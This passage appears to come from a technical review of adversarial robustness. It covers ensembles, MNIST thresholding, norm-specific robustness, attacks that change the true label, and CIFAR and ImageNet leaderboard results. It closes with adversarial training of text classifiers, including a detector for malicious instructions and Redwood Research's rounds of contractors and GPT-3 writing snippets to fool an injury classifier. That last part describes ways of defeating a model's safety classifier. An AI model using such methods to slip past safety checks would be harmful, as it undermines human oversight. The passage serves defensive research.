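A mixed classifier is a good choice for a defender who already has an accurate network, a robust one, and enough compute to run both. It can recover clean accuracy without another compute-intensive round of adversarial training. A new project may not need one, because the transformer of Wu and colleagues, a single network, has higher clean and robust accuracy than MixedNUTS.

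Using several similar robust networks is harder to justify. Grefenstette and colleagues gained five points from joint training over a single network of equal size, but Gowal and colleagues gained 8.7 points by training a single network on extra photographs, which didn't slow prediction. A defender should therefore usually add data first, then train an ensemble jointly if there is computation to spare. Having ordinary networks vote isn't worth the extra computation as a defence against white-box attacks.

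Ensemble adversarial training adds no computation at prediction time, and it can help when attackers can neither see the model nor query it freely. If they can do either, many-step adversarial training is safer.

Before adopting an ensemble, the defender should attack its combined output and also test it on adversarial examples made against each member and against a version with a simpler combining rule. These attacks should average over any randomness in the ensemble. The best member alone and a single network with the same compute budget should face equally strong attacks. If the ensemble doesn't beat both by more than the sampling error, a single network is the better choice because it takes less compute to run and is much easier to test.

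## Why results on handwritten digits mislead

One line of preprocessing makes an ordinary network fairly robust on MNIST, because most of the dataset's pixels are almost completely black or white. Any MNIST defence therefore needs a simple baseline for comparison.

### Mostly black and white pixels

In the 2017 paper that introduced ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues report that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) similarly found in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* that about 82% of pixels are near 0, 8% are near 1, and the rest are spread fairly evenly in between.

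Binarisation, or thresholding, turns every pixel below 0.5 into 0 and every other pixel into 1. The usual MNIST budget lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3. A pixel at 0.1 can therefore rise only to 0.4, which still becomes 0. Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold. Without thresholding, the attacker could change all 784 pixels in an image, but on average only about 47 (6%) are in this range, probably mostly along the edges of the pen strokes.

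### How much robustness thresholding gives

Three studies put a threshold in front of an ordinary convolutional network, gave it no adversarial training, and used a perturbation budget of 0.3. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) is the third.

| Study | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | many-step FGSM | at least 88.6% |
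| Eykholt and colleagues | PGD with momentum, 100 steps, 20 starts | 74.64% |
| Schott and colleagues | worst result from many attacks, some without gradients | 64% |

The networks differ, but the falling accuracy suggests that the first attack missed many adversarial examples. A threshold masks gradients because a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the threshold's output. Schott and colleagues therefore used an approximate gradient, as BPDA does, along with transferred examples and attacks that need only the predicted label. The network with the threshold still kept 64% accuracy. The same tests reduced an ordinary network to 0% and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues to 88%. A new MNIST defence that scores 60% at this budget may therefore be no better than rounding the pixels.

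Eykholt and colleagues also combined thresholding with PGD training and tested the networks slightly beyond the training budget.

| Network | Clean | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, ordinary training | 98.93% | 74.64% | 64.11% |
| PGD training | 98.04% | 89.72% | 34.88% |
| Threshold and PGD training | 99.29% | 91% | 87.13% |

PGD training alone beats thresholding alone by 15 points at the customary budget of 0.3 but loses by 29 points at 0.35, so ranking methods on MNIST only at 0.3 can be very misleading. Combining the two reached 90% robust accuracy in about 19 minutes, compared with 273 minutes for PGD training alone, although these timings come from an easier test with a single starting point.

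### Learned thresholds and hand-made ones

PGD training leads networks to develop thresholds of their own. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST networks, they found that the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

ReLU(αx − β)

where x is a pixel value, α and β are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer thus produces three copies of the image with different thresholds. The researchers then built this and other features of the robust networks into new networks by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image.

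A ReLU filter is a weaker kind of threshold than binarisation, so this need not contradict binarisation's success. The table shows how an attack of 0.3 affects a black pixel and a white one.

| Pixel change | ReLU(x − 0.3) | ReLU(x − 0.7) | First filter minus second | Binarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 1 → 0.7 | 0.7 → 0.4 | 0.3 → 0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 1 → 1 |

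Each ReLU filter removes changes to the black background but lets changes to the ink through. Subtracting one filter's output from the other's would remove the ink changes too, but the later layers have to learn this subtraction, and only adversarial training encourages it. Binarisation removes changes to both the background and the ink before the network receives the image. This probably explains why the results differ, although Mądry and colleagues don't describe their hand-made networks in enough detail to be sure.

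The size of the budget may also matter. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used two fixed ReLU filters of this kind as a network's first layer and nearly matched the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1, without changing the training. At that budget, an attacker can lower a white pixel only to 0.9, so far less of the change gets through the filters.

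### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues also argue that robust learning can need far more training examples than ordinary learning, and that nearly binary data is an exception. Their first model has two classes and d inputs. Each input averages about +1 or −1, with the signs reversed between the classes, and has a standard deviation of up to roughly d^(1/4). One training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. For robustness at a budget of ε, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough, and no method can succeed with fewer than ε²√d / log d, up to a constant factor.

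An invented example with 10,000 inputs and σ = 5 shows where the extra requirement comes from. Suppose a linear classifier reverses the signs of training examples from the second class, then uses the average of all the training examples as its weights. As with the three-input classifier, an attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

| Training examples | Average clean score | Standard deviation of the score | Largest shift at ε = 0.5 |
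|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 20,300 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 700 | 5,800 |

A classifier trained on one example almost always gives clean inputs a positive score, which is correct here, but an attacker can make the score negative for nearly every input. The weights include the example's random variation, so they average about 4 in absolute value instead of 1. This noise largely cancels out in a clean score, but an attacker can exploit every weight, whether it comes from signal or noise. Averaging 25 examples removes enough noise to make the classifier robust.

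In the second model, every input value is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern only slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But rounding each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is again enough.

Real images are more complicated than either model, but the experiments showed a similar contrast. On MNIST, a PGD-trained network had about 90% robust accuracy, with similar results on training and test images. On CIFAR-10, a network learned to withstand the attack on nearly all its training images but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Adding the threshold layer sharply reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Easily achieving robustness on MNIST is therefore little reason to expect the same when training on CIFAR-10's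 50,000 colour photographs.

### Robustness in only one norm

Even on MNIST, the robustness of a PGD-trained network may depend heavily on the norm used to measure perturbations. Schott and colleagues tested six classifiers with a wide range of attacks and counted the worst result for each image. They limited perturbations to 0.3 in ℓ∞, 1.5 in ℓ2 and 12 pixels in ℓ0.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
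|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Network with binarised input | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% | 53% | 34% |
| PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, binarised | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The PGD-trained network was the most robust in ℓ∞ and the least robust in ℓ0, where changing a median of 4 pixels was enough to fool it, compared with 9 for the ordinary network. No pixel changed by more than 0.3 during PGD training, so the network wasn't trained to withstand a black pixel turning white, and its thresholds don't help against such a change.

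The ℓ2 results also depend on the choice of attack. The PGD-trained network kept 88% accuracy under a many-step gradient attack and 91% under DeepFool, but only 37% under the boundary attack, which needs no gradients. Mądry and colleagues had estimated that the median ℓ2 change needed to fool the network was more than 5, but the boundary attack found a median of 1.4. The learned thresholds probably mask the gradients, since small changes to black pixels don't affect the thresholds' output. A network can therefore be robust in ℓ∞ while gradient-based attacks greatly overstate its robustness in another norm.

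Analysis by synthesis, Schott and colleagues' own defence, trains a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best explains the image. The most effective attacks on it often produced images that looked partway between two digits, while attacks on the PGD-trained network produced images that made little sense to people. But the defence is hard to attack with gradients because it searches for the best explanation of every input. The researchers acknowledge that this could give it an unfair advantage, although they designed one attack specifically for it. The defence also scales poorly, and a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 had only 54% accuracy on clean images.

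Small rotations also make attacks more effective. When Tramèr and colleagues only rotated each digit by 20°, accuracy stayed above 95%. When they then ran many-step FGSM on the rotated digits, both their binarised network and the PGD-trained network fell to 65%. Flipping five random pixels as well brought both networks below 50%.

### When the correct label changes

The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label, which is not always true on MNIST. For example, suppose an attacker draws faint strokes with a brightness of 0.4 that turn a 1 into a 4. A person sees a 4, but binarising the image at a threshold of 0.5 erases the strokes, so the network still classifies the image as a 1.

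This failure is called excessive invariance because the classifier's prediction stays the same despite a change that matters. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, searched for such changes automatically. For each test image, they found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of shape. They then altered the test image, within the budget, to resemble that training image, and asked 40 people to label the results. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added a larger budget and images altered by hand.

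| Change to the image | Images that people labelled as a different digit |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Each figure comes from about 100 images, and the automated ones depend on how many people must agree on a new label for it to count. In the 2019 study, 48 of the ℓ0 images and 14 of the ℓ∞ images were given the same new digit by at least 70% of the people who saw them, which is fewer than the table suggests. Even these lower figures show that a budget of 0.3 is too large for some MNIST images.

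At 0.4, the problem is severe. The 2020 study tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that it would keep the original label on 87% of test images for any change up to that size. Its label matched people's on 60% of the automated examples but only 12% of the handmade ones. People changed their answer on 88% of the handmade images, so a classifier that always kept the original label would score about the same. The guarantee was correct, but on many images the label it preserved was wrong after the change.

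By the same reasoning, raising robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 beyond a certain point makes a classifier worse at reading digits. Suppose a network really keeps the original label under every permitted change on 89% of images, and that some permitted change alters the correct label on 26%. At least 15% of images must then belong to both groups, and the network misclassifies at least one permitted version of each.

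It is less clear whether training for robustness makes excessive invariance worse. In the 2020 study, more robust networks disagreed with people more often, and even training at budgets below 0.1 increased the problem. The 2019 results are mixed. On the ℓ∞ images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network was also wrong every time. On the relabelled ℓ0 images, the ordinary network agreed with people 54% of the time and a network designed for ℓ0 robustness 38%. But analysis by synthesis, which is also much more robust in ℓ0 than an ordinary network, agreed with people 58% of the time.

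### MNIST and CIFAR-10 compared directly

MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments often use different networks and budgets, so a difference in results could come from either. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, kept both fixed. They enlarged the MNIST images to the size of CIFAR-10 images and trained 20 networks of each architecture on each dataset, with the same starting weights and settings. They then attacked the networks with FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3 and calculated

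R = (1 / (0.3 · f(0))) ∫ f(ε) dε

where f(ε) is accuracy at budget ε and the integral runs from 0 to 0.3. R is therefore the average accuracy over these budgets as a fraction of clean accuracy.

They also blended each digit with a photograph in equal parts and trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. The table gives R at the end of training.

| Architecture | MNIST | Blend, naming the digit | Blend, naming the object | CIFAR-10 |
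|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| ResNet50, a large convolutional network | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| One hidden layer of 7,500 units | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Without any defence, the MNIST networks score between four and nine times as high as the CIFAR-10 networks. In the blended images, naming the digit was more robust than naming the object but less robust than naming the digit in plain MNIST, so both the task and the image help to explain the gap. Blending halves the contrast between ink and background, which makes any fixed budget larger relative to that contrast. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) also found that contrast and input size strongly affected both attacks and defences across five image datasets.

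The exact ratios are less informative than the direction of the difference, because most of the range up to 0.3 lies far beyond the point where the CIFAR-10 networks fail, and the only attack was FGSM. MNIST networks are harder to fool, but they are not safe. In Eykholt and colleagues' test, PGD at 0.3 reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 0%.

Methods for detecting adversarial examples show a similar gap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such methods, including the extra "adversarial" class of Grosse and colleagues and a separate detector by Gong and colleagues. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, these two detected 98.5% and 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, detecting 70% meant also rejecting 40% of clean images. If 100 of every 1,000 CIFAR-10 images were adversarial, the detector would flag 70 of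 them and 360 clean images, so about five in six flagged images would be clean.

The developers of these two defences had not claimed that they worked on CIFAR-10. But the defences also failed on MNIST when the attacker knew about them. Carlini and Wagner changed the attack's loss so that it had to fool the classifier and avoid detection at the same time, and the attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 change to an image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 against the extra class and to 2.31 against the separate detector. On CIFAR-10, it rose by less than 5%. Of the ten methods, two made a worthwhile difference only on simple datasets, and none forced the attack to change CIFAR-10 images visibly.

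### What MNIST is good for

Despite these problems, MNIST is a sensible place to start. Its images are small and networks train on it quickly, so a defender can find bugs in an attack, such as a wrong sign or a missing projection step, in minutes. The defender can also quickly repeat a training run from several random starts, which helps separate a real improvement from luck.

Small networks also make exact verification more practical. A verifier either proves that no input in a region receives a given wrong label or finds one that does. This gets harder quickly as networks grow, because each ReLU unit can be active or inactive, so each added unit can double the number of combinations. Verification can be demanding even on MNIST, where *DeepSafe* (2017) divided the training images into more than 7,500 clusters but ran the Reluplex verifier on only the ten densest, with a limit of 12 hours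 for each. In two of these clusters, the search found adversarial examples for every wrong label except the least likely one. Such results are useful for checking attacks, because an adversarial example that the verifier finds and PGD misses shows that the PGD attack needs improvement.

MNIST makes it easier to study whether an attack changes the correct label. Images of different digits can be close enough pixel by pixel for a program to turn one into another, and most people can read the resulting images. The tests in *MNIST-C* (2019) measure how well classifiers handle corrupted digits and expose failures that measures of adversarial robustness miss.

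Failure on MNIST is usually more informative than success. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that if a defence against norm-limited changes works on any image task, it should work on MNIST, because the pixels are nearly binary and the digits are mostly easy to tell apart. A defence that fails there under a correct attack is therefore unlikely to work on photographs. Exceptions include a network too small for adversarial training and a method that relies on colour or texture, so the defender should rule these out before abandoning the idea.

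A good MNIST result shows that a method can work on nearly binary images within the tested threat model. To show that the robustness comes from the method itself, the defender should add a threshold to an ordinary network and attack it as hard as the defended one. This comparison would be useful for the noise and comparison defence of Lin and colleagues, whose MNIST results don't show how much the defence adds to simple rounding. The test should also include budgets above and below 0.3, as well as ℓ2 and ℓ0 attacks. If the method still does better than the thresholded network, it is worth trying on photographs, but the MNIST score is almost no help in predicting how well it will do there.

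Research on adversarial training seems to rely on MNIST much less than in 2018. The main RobustBench leaderboards use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the 2026 comparisons of fast training methods by Teymourian and colleagues and by Pan and Yao mainly use CIFAR-10. MNIST still appears in work on formal methods, where small networks are an advantage. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, for example, used an adversarially trained MNIST network in 2024. These examples suggest that a new defence tested only on MNIST would now be unusual, but they aren't a systematic survey.

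## What CIFAR-10 results say about larger and more varied images

CIFAR-10 is a much harder test than MNIST. Its photographs have colour, cluttered backgrounds and objects seen from many angles, and rounding the pixels doesn't make a classifier robust. But it is still a simple dataset. The images are too small to show much fine detail, and a classifier only has to choose among ten classes, most of which look quite different, such as ships and frogs. A typical ImageNet input has 49 times as many pixels and belongs to one of 1,000 classes.

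### The best results on three datasets

The table shows the highest robust accuracies on the RobustBench leaderboards in spring 2026, along with higher results that the leaderboards don't include. Wu and colleagues obtained the higher CIFAR results with their transformers. The higher ImageNet result is from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Both groups ran AutoAttack themselves.

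| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Clean, leaderboard | Robust, leaderboard | Robust, best elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 71.0% |

The two CIFAR datasets have the same image size and number of training images and are tested with the same perturbation budget, so comparing them shows what happens when the number of classes grows. The same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, trained with 50 million generated images for each dataset, has 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and, according to RobustBench, 42.66% on CIFAR-100. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the drop. Of the images labeled correctly without an attack, 76% are still labeled correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, but only 57% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, an attacker has 99 wrong labels to choose from instead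 of 9, and some are very close to the right one, such as oak tree for maple tree. CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many real training images per class.

ImageNet scores have a larger sampling error than CIFAR-10 scores because the standard ImageNet test uses 5,000 images. At 60% accuracy, the 95% margin is about ±1.4 points. The top five networks on the ImageNet leaderboard are 1.2 points apart, so their order is unreliable.

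### Why 8/255 and 4/255 are not comparable

The strength of a perturbation budget depends on the size of the image and on how the classifier uses its pixels, so the table doesn't show that ImageNet is easier than CIFAR-100 or that ImageNet networks face an attack half as strong.

| Largest change the budget allows | CIFAR, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| To one pixel value | 0.031 | 0.016 |
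| In ℓ2 | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| In ℓ1 | 96 | 2,361 |
| To the average of a region covering 1/1,024 of the image | 0.031 | 0.016 |

Measured by ℓ1 norm, the ImageNet attacker can change an image 24.5 times as much as the CIFAR-10 attacker. This is the relevant measure for a linear classifier whose weights are equally large on both datasets, because each extra pixel lets the attacker shift the classifier's output a little further in the same direction.

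The last row supports the opposite conclusion. One CIFAR pixel covers 1/1,024 of the image, the same share as a block of 7 × 7 pixels on ImageNet. If a classifier began by averaging each block, the extra pixels would not help the attacker, and the ImageNet budget would in effect be half the CIFAR budget. Real networks use both fine detail and broad shapes, so there is no fixed conversion between the budgets. The classes, training images and networks also differ between the two datasets, so the only safe comparisons are between classifiers on the same dataset at the same budget.

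### What changed in ImageNet training

Robust accuracy on ImageNet doubled in about four years, according to *RobustBench*.

| Year | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12, a transformer | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| 2023 | Swin-L, a transformer | 78.92% | 59.56% |

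Part of the gain came from architecture. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared vision transformers with ConvNeXts, which are modern convolutional networks. Both normally start with a "patch stem", a layer that cuts the image into separate squares and summarises each in a single step. The researchers replaced it with a "convolutional stem", a short series of ordinary convolutional layers. This small change, together with a better training scheme, improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and improved it even more against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training.

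*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* reports 50.2% robust accuracy for the smallest ConvNeXt, which has 28.6 million weights. RobustBench lists this model at 49.46%, compared with 34.96% for the best ResNet-50, a network of similar size. The two were also trained differently, so architecture alone doesn't account for the 14.5-point gap.

The 71.0% result came from a large increase in scale. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer with a billion weights, five times as many as the largest earlier robust networks, on more than a billion images from the web. These images have captions instead of class labels, so the researchers used a second, frozen network to turn each caption into a list of numbers, and trained the transformer to produce a matching list from the image. The attack changes the image to make the two lists differ.

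To keep the computation manageable, they trained for a long stage on images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels with a one-step attack, then for a short stage at 224 × 224 pixels with a three-step attack. They tested the method on a smaller transformer, using ImageNet alone and a 20-step PGD attack.

| First stage | Second stage | First-stage computation | Clean | Robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | yes | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
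| 112 × 112 | yes | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 112 × 112 | no | 0.25 | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| 224 × 224, three-quarters of each image hidden at random | yes | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the images lowered robust accuracy by two points, and leaving out the second stage lowered it by another 13. Robustness learned at low resolution therefore carried over only partly until the network had trained on full-size images. This is a reason for caution in applying CIFAR-10 results to larger and more varied images, although only the resolution changed here, not the objects or classes.

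Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage doubled that stage's computation but left robust accuracy unchanged at 52.5%. This is a little surprising, because one-step training on CIFAR-10 often collapses. The three-step attacks in the second stage may repair most of the damage from one-step training.

The largest network also beat earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks and 13 under ℓ1 attacks. Both the network and the dataset were far larger than before, so the main result doesn't show how much each contributed.

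### Whether methods keep their ranking

Broad findings from CIFAR-10 carry over quite well. More data and larger networks also help on ImageNet, and fast one-step training ranks near the bottom of both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet leaderboards. Defences that fail on CIFAR-10 also tend to fail on other datasets. MeanSparse seemed to improve a CIFAR-10 network until it was tested with a stronger attack, and the same happened on CIFAR-100. There it raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%, but under the best known attack, accuracy is 42.25% with MeanSparse and 42.66% without it.

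Exact rankings are less reliable. A modified WideResNet from 2023 is fourth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 71.07%, while its ImageNet version is seventeenth, with 48.94%. Some of that drop in rank reflects stronger competition, because the ImageNet leaders are mostly large transformers and ConvNeXts. But rankings can change even between the two CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, the XCiT-L12 transformer scores 57.58%, 6.6 points behind the 64.20% of a WideResNet-70-16 trained with a million generated images. On CIFAR-100, the two are about level, at 35.08% and 34.64%.

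For years, WideResNets ranked above transformers on the CIFAR-10 robustness leaderboard. Wu and colleagues noticed that transformers led on ImageNet, and their transformers overtook the WideResNets on CIFAR-10 too when trained on enough generated images. The earlier ranking therefore showed which architecture worked best with little data, so it is a poor guide for projects with plenty of data.

### When an attack really changes the picture

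Some changes within the usual MNIST budget alter the correct label, so 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target there. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the same problem on CIFAR-10, using the network that scored 73.71%.

AutoAttack left 2,629 of the 10,000 test images misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the original versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This generous rule allows for images that are hard to label but still recognisable.

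By this rule, 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of the images the network got wrong and 7% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like the wrong object. The others no longer showed any clear object.

The often-quoted figure of about 10% is the three people's estimated error rate on all 10,000 attacked test images, not just the successful attacks. On average, they gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images they labelled. The estimate assumes they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, which would make their accuracy on the full set 90.46%. It does not measure human robustness, because the attack was aimed at the network and not at the people.

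Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% (7,371 of 10,000) to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273). People score 96.46% by the same calculation. The network is therefore closer to human performance than 73.71% suggests, but most of its failures are real, since people could still read 1,902 of the images it misclassified.

The correction is biased, though, because it removes only images on which this network failed and so can only raise the score. Nobody checked whether permitted changes could also alter the object in the other 7,371 images, in which case keeping the original label would be a mistake. Another network would fail on different images, so the reduced test set would not rank the two networks fairly.

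Some of the invalid images may not have been caused by the attack. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack, and AutoAttack normally leaves such images unchanged. Human accuracy on the original versions was also well below 100%. The exact share of invalid images is very uncertain because there were only three raters, all from the research team. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that 100% robust accuracy is a sensible target at 8/255.

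The share also depends on the network. An attack can fool a weak classifier with changes that look like faint noise, but a robust one may be fooled only when the image starts to resemble another object. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on robust networks also misled people on ImageNet, but it is unknown how much this affects ImageNet scores. For now, the 79.49% figure should not be used as a guide for correcting other results.

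### How many images a network assigns to a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for why networks remain easy to fool on both datasets. They argue that a network confidently assigns far too many images to each class, including vast numbers that look like noise to a person. If the images it classifies as cats nearly fill the space of possible images, every picture of a dog is close to one of them.

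To explore a class, they start from random noise and repeatedly change the image to raise the probability of that class, stopping when it passes 90%. They do this up to a million times, then measure in how many directions the resulting images vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Each λⱼ is the variance of the images along one of a set of independent directions. If the variances along three directions are 4, 4 and 0, the ratio is 8²/32 = 2. If they are 9, 1 and 0, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is along one direction.

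CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. The set of images that an ordinary network assigned to a class had a dimension of about 3,060, while the set of real photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10. Across 18 networks, dimension tended to fall as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks. If each direction allowed only two distinct values, 10 directions would give about a thousand combinations and 250 would give about 10⁷⁵, which is the difference that "exponential" in the paper's title refers to.

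A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, also fell as robustness rose. In the few classes with the lowest dimension, the generated images began to resemble their class. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, whose classes had dimensions of 140, 133 and 80.

ImageNet shows the same pattern. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a dimension of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class, and more robust networks again had lower dimensions. These tests covered nine classes and used a confidence threshold of 80%. Because the two datasets agree, the effect is unlikely to be specific to tiny images.

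The researchers use a simple model to explain why dimension should matter. Suppose the images in a class form an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D possible directions, and that its centre and the starting image are both random. The expected squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Each direction in which the class doesn't extend adds 1/6. With the radii they chose, the result for CIFAR-10 is about 510 when d is 10, and it drops to about 50 in their simulation when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions.

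But the same formula gives 470 when d is 250. In this model, the most robust networks have already gained nearly all the distance that a lower dimension can provide, yet they still fail on more than a quarter of test images under attack. The model may explain why ordinary networks are so fragile, but it is little help in finding a fix for the remaining failures.

The measurements have weaknesses too. Robust networks typically give correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs only 60–70% confidence, so a threshold of 90% excludes most real images from the class being measured. This might partly explain the lower dimension. The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because it includes every image a network would place in a class but only the photographs in a dataset. People would recognise many drawings and oddly coloured images of cats that CIFAR-10 doesn't contain.

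The researchers correlate dimension with robust accuracy, and some correlation is to be expected because both depend on how far an input must move to change the network's answer. A tiny change to a noise image is enough to make an ordinary network confident, so the finished samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A robust network needs larger changes, which push the samples towards shared patterns.

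Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found a similar relationship for the number of directions in which a network's weights, rather than its inputs, affect the loss. Adversarial training lowered this number, and networks with lower values were generally more robust. The ResNets on ImageNet were among the clear exceptions, and the researchers caution that their results don't establish cause and effect.

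Correlations like these can support a prediction that a new network with a low dimension will probably be fairly robust. They can't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust, or that robustness is impossible without it, because adversarial training could separately lower the dimension and increase robustness. A stronger test would be to train matched networks with and without a direct penalty on dimension, then compare them under AutoAttack and an adaptive attack.

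### Choosing test datasets for a claim

A claim should be tested on images at least as large and varied as those it covers. If a method is said to work in general, it should be tested on datasets that differ in both resolution and number of classes, and compared with the same undefended and adversarially trained baselines on each.

| Claim | Smallest reasonable test |
|---|---|
| The attack and training code work | MNIST, with a thresholded network for comparison |
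| The method improves robustness on small photographs | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255 |
| The method improves robustness on photographs in general | Both CIFAR datasets, plus ImageNet at 4/255 and full resolution with a modern architecture |
| A particular classifier is safe to use | Images from the actual application, at a budget and with kinds of change that suit it |

No public dataset is enough to support the last claim. In a small RobustBench example, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 74.4% of images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption, but a defender who expects fog still has to test on foggy images. Showing a sample of the successful adversarial examples to people who haven't seen the originals is also worthwhile. If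 they often choose a different label, the perturbation budget is too large for the task.

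## Retraining text classifiers in rounds

If an attacker changes an image only slightly, such as by at most 8/255 per pixel value, the defender can usually reuse the original label. Text has no equivalent limit because an attacker can only replace, add or remove words, and the number of words changed is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve it even if every word is different.

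A classifier converts text into numbers, so a defender could set a budget for changes to those numbers rather than to the text. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tries this with an ℓ∞ budget but calls such attacks "only very crude proxies" for real rewording, partly because the altered numbers may not match any actual text. It therefore also uses a language model to paraphrase the malicious passages.

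Without a perturbation budget, the defender needs another way to know the correct label for an adversarial example. Some researchers allow only edits that shouldn't change the label. Others let attackers write whatever they like, then pay people to label each text. The second approach is closer to real misuse, but it is slow, and the labellers sometimes disagree.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

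Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, let their attackers write freely. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and wanted to make failures rare enough for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. In their test case, a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier with 304 million weights had to reject the new sentence if it introduced an injury to a person or an animal. Injuries included illness, death and anything else at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

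The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, 10% of them injurious. In each of three rounds, they collected snippets that fooled the current classifier, had people label them, and trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

| Round | Source of the new snippets | Number added | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | contractors writing by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
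| 2 | GPT-3 paraphrases of the handwritten snippets | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | contractors rewriting snippets with a software tool | 4,904 | 62% |

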